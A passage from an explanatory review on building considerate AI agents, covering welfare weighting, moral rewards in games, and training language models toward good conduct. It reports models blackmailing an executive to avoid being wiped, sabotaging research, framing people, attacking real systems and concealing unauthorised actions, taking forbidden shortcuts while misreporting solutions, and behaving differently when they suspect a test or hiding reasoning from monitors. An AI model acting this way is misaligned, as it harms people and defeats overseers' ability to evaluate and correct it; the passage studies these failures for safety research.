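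The robot chef cannot learn from the behaviour of later users who have not arrived yet. Its designers can estimate value functions from past users of the kitchen, but this works badly for people with rare needs. Suppose 1 student in 50 has an allergy and loses 20 points if the kitchen is not disinfected, and disinfecting it takes the robot one extra step. The expected loss is 0.4 points, so a robot with a caring coefficient of 1 does not disinfect. If she loses 100 points instead, the expected loss is 2 and the robot disinfects. Rescaling everybody's worst outcome to −20 would bring the expected loss back to 0.4, and the robot would again leave the kitchen as it is.

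Some people want to harm others. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy and malice from his sum of utilities, arguing that goodwill towards a person does not require helping him hurt somebody else. A designer who follows Harsanyi must decide which preferences are malicious, and can no longer claim to take people's preferences as they are.

Heitzig and Potham do not filter goals, but their robot's aversion to inequality gives some protection. If one resident wanted help controlling an equally powerful resident, the robot would refuse to shift power between them unless the first would gain a very large amount and the second would lose only a little.

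#### Animals

Cats and cows appear in several of the experiments, but they affect the agent only because a researcher wrote them into the reward or the test. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that any being that can suffer has interests, and that those interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. In 2022, he and Yip Fai Tse complained that work on AI ethics rarely mentioned animals, although AI affects many of them.

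Some philosophers disagree because they see morality as a set of rules that rational agents could agree on. Peter Carruthers concluded from this that animals have no direct claim on us, since they cannot take part in such an agreement. The standard reply is that infants and people with severe dementia cannot take part either. Carruthers answered that rational agents would still want rules that protect all human beings, because a society that excluded some of them would be unstable. On that view, the resident at the garden door is protected because others insist on it, and many people will find this a poor explanation of why it would be wrong to shut her in.

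Including animals raises the measurement problem again. An open gate benefits the deer that eats the vegetables and harms the gardener. Nobody can ask the deer how much the vegetables matter to it, and a robot that compared the deer and the gardener by the number of goals each can attain would favour the gardener from the start.

### Whether reinforcement learners matter morally

A considerate robot could also count the rewards of another company's delivery robot. If it did so without rescaling them, that company could multiply its robot's rewards by 100 and make considerate robots give way to it. This is a good practical reason to rescale the rewards, but it leaves open whether things can go well or badly for the delivery robot itself.

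Tomasik argued in 2014 that the reinforcement learners of the time deserved a very small but nonzero amount of moral concern. His argument has three premises:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many welfare-relevant operations a mind performs and how complex they are.
2. Artificial reinforcement learning copies, in simplified form, operations that animal brains perform. Bursts of dopamine in the midbrain, for example, closely follow the same prediction error that drives many learning algorithms.
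3. These operations matter to welfare, because they give an agent goals and record whether things are going better or worse for it.

He thought a learning program matters very little. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, and he guessed that each of its updates might matter thousands of times more than one update of a learning program. But a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, so the learners on a graduate student's laptop might together matter about as much as one insect. He suggested borrowing the "three Rs" of animal research: replace reinforcement learning with other methods where possible, reduce the number of agents, and refine the training, for example by using rewards instead of punishments.

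Tomasik's own example of the pole-balancing program makes that last suggestion hard to apply, because turning punishments into rewards by adding a constant does not change the program's behaviour. Daswani and Leike, who followed up his work, have a partial answer. Once an agent has learned the new values, the added constant no longer affects its happiness as they define it, so the sign of that happiness separates good from bad regardless of how the designer wrote the rewards. They do not claim that the agent feels anything, and they treat consciousness as a separate problem that may determine whose happiness we should care about.

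Many critics would reject Tomasik's first premise. The philosopher Steve Torrance argued that his own consciousness is an objective fact, and that anyone who denied it would be factually wrong, not just taking a different attitude. If he is right, a program may have no consciousness at all. Tomasik replies that anyone who is unsure should still give the program some probability of being conscious, and therefore some weight. He accepts that similar reasoning could give a minuscule weight to database software and even to folding proteins, which a critic can take as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

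Other philosophers argue that welfare does not require consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on some leading theories, having a desire just means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy it. Even a simple reinforcement learner might then have desires, and on a desire theory of welfare its life could go well or badly. Their main claim concerns agents that are built around language models and keep written records of their goals and plans. One such agent in a simulated town set out to hold a Valentine's Day party and invited all the residents.

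*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly proposes treating systems as candidates for moral concern if they have an organised standpoint on their own past, present and future. This would not rule out shutting them down or correcting them. The paper acknowledges Veit's (2026) opposing view that welfare requires sentience. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) sets moral status aside and argues that welfare-like states in AI systems are worth studying because they would affect how the systems behave.

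This debate affects how to read the earlier formulas. A robot with both caring coefficients at 1 maximises the sum of its own return and a resident's, which appears to add up two individuals' welfare. If the robot has no welfare, its return stands for something else, most likely its owner's interest in getting the linen delivered quickly.

### Who sets the weights

At present, the designer who writes the reward function usually decides whose welfare counts, since most of the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues surveyed don't specify who should. Designers understand the formulas but may never have met the people the robot will live among. The robot's owners know those people better but have their own interests. For example, a short-staffed care home could speed up deliveries by reducing the weight the reward function gives to residents' sleep.

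The people affected know most about their own lives, but if they report their own losses, they have a reason to exaggerate. A resident who reports a squeaky wheel as a 100-point loss will get more consideration than one who is honest. Rescaling limits this but has the side effects shown above. Animals, later users and some residents cannot report anything, so someone else has to report on their behalf.

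Voting is harder for the owner to manipulate, but it does not protect minorities. If 50 students vote on whether the robot should spend an extra step disinfecting the kitchen, the 49 without allergies can outvote the one who needs it. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest setting credences in moral theories by surveying the people concerned, which has the same weakness, because the influence of a theory that protects the student with the allergy would depend on how many people supported it.

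Sen also wants the people concerned to decide, but through public discussion as well as voting. He does not expect them to agree on exact numbers, and they may not need to. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. All four will still prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one unit of health and two of literacy. A care home could look for the same kind of agreement about sleep and prompt deliveries, and give the robot only the comparisons everyone agrees on.

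The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further than Sen by proposing a list of central capabilities that a constitution should guarantee to everyone up to a certain level. The designers could protect the student with the allergy in a similar way, by making a safe kitchen a fixed requirement and letting the students vote on the rest. Somebody must still decide what belongs on the list, but a short list of basic protections is easier to agree on than a full set of weights.

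#### The pluralistic proposal

Alamdari and colleagues present their considerate agent as a way to achieve *pluralistic alignment*, which means making AI fit the diversity of human values instead of a single set. The agent should pursue the welfare of the group and protect other agents' ability to act where this serves the same end, but it need not conform to their preferences.

The proposal includes several of the tools above. It lets designers use separate caring coefficients, maximin, the Gini function in place of a sum, and a vote to combine the views within a group. Another formula multiplies the probability that someone will want to use a skill by the value of using it, so that options don't all count equally.

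The proposal is attractive mainly because the agent does not need to decide whose outlook is correct. The same list can include value functions for a student who wants a spotless kitchen and one who only wants the milk left alone. Its weakness is that everything people care about must be expressed as a value function. A resident may believe that a robot should never enter her bedroom, whatever good it might do there. A value function would turn this prohibition, like any other, into a penalty, and the robot would enter whenever others stood to gain more than the penalty.

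*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the wider approach that this proposal largely follows. It rejects the idea that aligning an AI with several people means maximising the satisfaction of their combined preferences, and argues that preferences are not basic enough for that role. Alamdari and colleagues could reply that their value functions could describe health or safety instead of preferences. The designers would then have to defend their own view of what is good for people.

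People also disagree about how to combine welfare, and the proposal does not account for this. Some students may favour a sum and others a guarantee for the worst-off, but the agent needs one rule. Alamdari and colleagues offer several rules but do not say who should choose among them or set the coefficients. In their garden example, the third agent has to walk round Alice's fence but has no say in the coefficient that led to the fence.

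## Whether consideration carries over to language-model agents

A linen robot trained by Q-learning starts with no information about sleep, bedrooms or politeness. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it has been trained on text about all three before it receives any reward. When such a model works as an agent, its actions are pieces of text, such as a move in a game or a command to a computer. Its policy is the probability it assigns to each possible text, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of text that earns more reward.

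Designers don't have to teach a language model most norms from scratch. NormGym's norms are an exception, because its makers invented them so that no model could know them. A model already knows familiar norms, such as those against theft and blackmail, but it is less clear whether it acts on them when its task gives it a reason not to. It is also unclear whether training that changes a model's conduct in one setting affects its conduct in another.

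### Harm in text adventures

Early tests used computer games in which the player reads a description of a scene and types what to do next. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 such games from the 1980s. The games award points for solving puzzles, mostly regardless of whether the player's actions are moral. For example, a player can earn points for gruesomely killing a lizard but gets none for helping an old man. When experts wrote out the quickest way to finish each game, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

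Students spent six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and marking every place where an action had moral significance. Each mark records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1. An action with a bad aspect counts as bad even if something else might justify it. An agent's immorality score is the total seriousness of the bad things it does to others in one episode of up to 100 actions.

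The agent itself had two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, suggested actions, and a Q-learning network chose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues added an "artificial conscience", a second language model trained to recognise immoral acts in short descriptions. If it scores an action *a* above a set threshold, the agent uses

*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − 10

where *c* is what the agent has seen so far. A deduction of 10 is large enough to rule out nearly any action. For comparison, the researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action, and they tried replacing the conscience with the students' own labels, which never miss a marked action:

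| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, learned conscience | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Q-value deduction, learned conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Q-value deduction, students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert's walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The learned conscience cut immorality by 39%. (The paper's text also gives 64%, which is roughly the drop divided by the new score instead of the old one.) Two of the 25 games account for about half of the drop, and immorality rose in three games. Most of the remaining harm came from the conscience's errors, since the same deduction almost eliminated immoral acts when it used the students' labels. The conscience's only input was the action, such as "I take the lamp", so it had no information about whose lamp it was.

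The comparison between the two ways of applying the conscience is of limited use because the penalty was only 0.5 points, while the Q-value deduction was 10. A larger penalty might have done better. One clear advantage of the Q-value deduction is that it works from the first step of training, so the agent doesn't have to commit a murder to learn that murder is penalised.

In another version, the researchers replaced the model that recognises immoral acts with one that estimates how pleasant a situation is. That agent did more harm overall (2.44) but slightly less of the most serious kind, so a designer who cares mainly about preventing disasters might prefer it.

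The agents' task scores hardly fell, but the agents had few points to lose, because none of the trained agents completed even 4% of the games on average. An agent good enough to finish them would keep encountering immoral actions that earn rewards, and a conscience would lower its score much more.

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) reports the one outside check of the labels, in which crowd workers judged 210 marked scenes, with five judgements for each. The paper then used only the judgements of good or bad, on which the workers agreed fairly well, and left out who was affected and how seriously. An immorality score that adds up degrees of seriousness may therefore be less reliable than a simple count of bad actions.

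The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) also uses text-based stories. The agent picks from a menu of actions, some of them unethical, and earns a reward when it achieves one of its goals. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that summarises the results, reports that reinforcement learners trained without ethical guardrails achieved their goals best and also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, showed a sharp trade-off between behaving ethically and achieving its goals. These results fit the suspicion that Jiminy Cricket's agents kept their scores because they were too weak to benefit from acting unethically.

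### Moral rewards for a language model

The artificial conscience blocks some of the agent's choices without changing the agent's own values. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead trained a language model directly on moral rewards like those they had given to small Q-learners. They argue that this makes the values explicit, whereas the usual training on human preferences leaves them implicit in thousands of comparisons between answers.

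Gemma2-2b-it, a model small enough to run on a personal device, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. The prompt showed these payoffs and each player's last move, but called the options "action1" and "action2" to keep the model from simply drawing on training data about the prisoner's dilemma.

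The researchers compared four rewards: the model's own payoff, the sum of both payoffs (utilitarian), a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time (deontological), and the model's own payoff with that penalty included. Any answer other than the two permitted actions lost 6 points. The payoffs make it easy to work out what each reward encourages. Whatever the partner does in the current round, defecting instead of cooperating changes the model's reward for that round as follows:

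| Reward | Partner cooperated last time | Partner defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | +1 | +1 |
| Utilitarian | −2 | −2 |
| Deontological | −3 | 0 |
| Own payoff and deontological | −2 | +1 |

The results mostly follow the table. After 1,000 rounds of training updates against a tit-for-tat partner, the model with the selfish reward defected, the utilitarian one cooperated, and the deontological one almost never defected against a cooperator. The model with the combined reward also rarely defected against a cooperator, but it defected about half the time overall. According to the table, the best strategy for that reward is tit-for-tat, which would protect the model from being exploited as Tennant and colleagues' unconditionally kind learners were. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that ethical constraints can likewise make language models more cooperative but easier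 to exploit.

The selfish model did badly at maximizing its own points, because steady cooperation earns more than defection against tit-for-tat. The training probably credited each answer only with the points from that round, so the model never learned that defecting would reduce its points in later rounds.

Tennant and colleagues also trained a model with the selfish reward for the first half of training and a moral reward for the second. The model unlearned much of its selfish strategy, and in later tests it played much like the models that had received only moral rewards. This method could therefore correct a model that has already learned to behave selfishly, at least in a game this simple.

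#### What transferred to other games

The researchers then tested the models in four new games against a partner that moved at random, with the options renamed "action3" and "action4". The deontological model followed its norm almost perfectly in all of them. The utilitarian model kept cooperating whatever the payoffs, even in a game where the players had to defect to get the highest total. Cooperating had always produced the highest total in training, so the model had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

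The deontological result is also weaker than it appears, because a model can avoid defecting against cooperators without reading the payoffs. The norm depends only on the partner's last move, so it is easy to carry from one game to another. Not needing the payoffs is also a practical advantage, since an agent outside the laboratory can often see what someone did but rarely knows how much they gained or lost.

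Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned to respond to the labels themselves. Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" and found that the models' behaviour changed. They concluded that the models could not reason about the familiar labels with their meanings reversed. The models also tended to follow the same pattern of choices in some unrelated prompts that offered these labels but had no payoffs. In the main transfer test, cooperation was still the lower-numbered option, so a model that had only learned to pick the first of two actions would have looked cooperative.

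*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that a moral framework has generalised. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, which leaves the reasons for it unclear, and instead applies reinforcement to the model's moral reasoning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a self-interested player and a morally motivated one would do, and trains GPT-4o to imitate those choices. It also uses a prisoner's dilemma, so *MoralReason*'s objection about narrow scenarios applies to this approach too.

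### Training on advice to change conduct

A stronger test of transfer is to train a model in one kind of situation and examine it in a very different one. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this after finding that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model handles a company's email and learns that the company is going to wipe it and that the man in charge of the decision is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In two other dilemmas, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

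Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried the obvious remedy. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate answers in which the assistant does nothing wrong. They then tried a training set in which a *user* has the dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would help with a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These are the average rates of misconduct across the three test dilemmas, with the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words):

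| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The more important difference was in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice did best overall and training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on cases like the test had mainly made the test less useful, since the model almost never blackmailed anyone in it but misbehaved far more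 often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's "constitution", which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues think the model learned from explanations of why some actions are better than others, and that examples of good conduct are often not enough on their own. This is plausible, though they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

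They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This may be partly because a model without suitable training treats the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and acts like an AI from science fiction. In one dilemma, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

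Most of these experiments used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the researchers say that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement also did not undo the benefit of the documents. Models trained on documents about the constitution kept their lead throughout later training that rewarded harmless behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools that the model did not need to reinforcement exercises about harmful requests. Conduct in the test dilemmas improved faster than with the plain exercises, which suggests that variety in training helps even when the added details are irrelevant.

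However, all of this reinforcement rewarded good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. A care home that kept training such a model on delivery times alone could not rely on the model's earlier training to protect the residents' sleep.

The test dilemmas also differ from the care-home robot's usual failure. A model that blackmails someone has recognized that this harms him, and its written reasoning often mentions the harm. The care-home robot wakes a resident while handling linen because nothing in its task draws attention to her, so a model that had learned to refuse blackmail might still overlook her.

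#### How far such training reaches

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another researcher at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

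The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found one training set that generalised well after trying others that did not, and they measured its success on older models with a limited set of tests. Lindsey describes how such training usually turns out in newer models and in real use. A developer can reasonably conclude that broad transfer is possible, but not that a new training set will produce it.

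*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why it is hard to predict whether consideration will carry over. The researchers had models read documents about their intended values before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. Like the nurse's walks down the long corridor, the examples fit more than one explanation, and documents that give the reason for the behaviour can determine which explanation the model adopts.

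Results are more encouraging for faults that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults, including deception and flattery. The agents devised training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents needed benchmarks, and a benchmark for deception is easier to write than one for failing to notice a person nobody has mentioned.

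### When a model suspects a test

A language model may recognise an AI safety test because its training data includes descriptions of such tests. A Q-learner cannot make this distinction, and it treats a simulated corridor and a real one alike if their states look the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

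This figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use, where an agent on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

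Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that it was a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose improved the results substantially, while giving them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. A care-home robot that mistook a test of consideration for a test of speed might hurry past the sleeping resident, and one that guessed the purpose correctly might take more care than it would on an ordinary night.

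*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an informal experiment that found a worrying change between two versions of Anthropic's Claude. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that it could pass by taking a forbidden shortcut, and it did so in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

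This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test makes no difference. But peralice's line also describes what the test measures, so it comes closer to naming the test's purpose, and naming the purpose did affect the OpenAI models. The post calls its results very tentative, and they come from a couple of days' work. It also shows how a good score can mislead. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a wider set of tasks, and some of those cases looked at first like mistakes by the grading program, but a closer look showed that the model had been making false statements about its solutions.

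Researchers often look for suspicion and bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. AISI and Lindsey warn that this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore recognise a test and adjust its behaviour without leaving any written sign.

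One way round this is to measure behaviour in real use, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between results in its safety tests and in real use. A care home could similarly compare how often residents wake on nights when the robot works and on nights when it does not.

### Trials with people

In most of these experiments, the agent could not help or harm any real person. The crowd workers who checked Jiminy Cricket judged scenes from a game, Tennant and colleagues' models played against programs, and the man with the affair is fictional. Even the learner trained on norms for pedestrians and vehicles played its tournament against other policies.

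Two of the considerate learners, Du and colleagues' spacecraft copilot and Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft building assistant, worked with people. These trials are good evidence that a learner can help a real person, but neither program was a language model trained on moral rewards or ethical advice.

In both trials, the person affected was also the person the program was meant to help. A participant who disliked the copilot could say so in the survey afterwards, and one who disliked a block could remove it. To test consideration for others, a trial would need to give the agent a task of its own, or a user to serve, and measure the effect on another person who had not asked for anything. It would also need to run long enough to include rare needs, such as those of the one student in fifty with an allergy.
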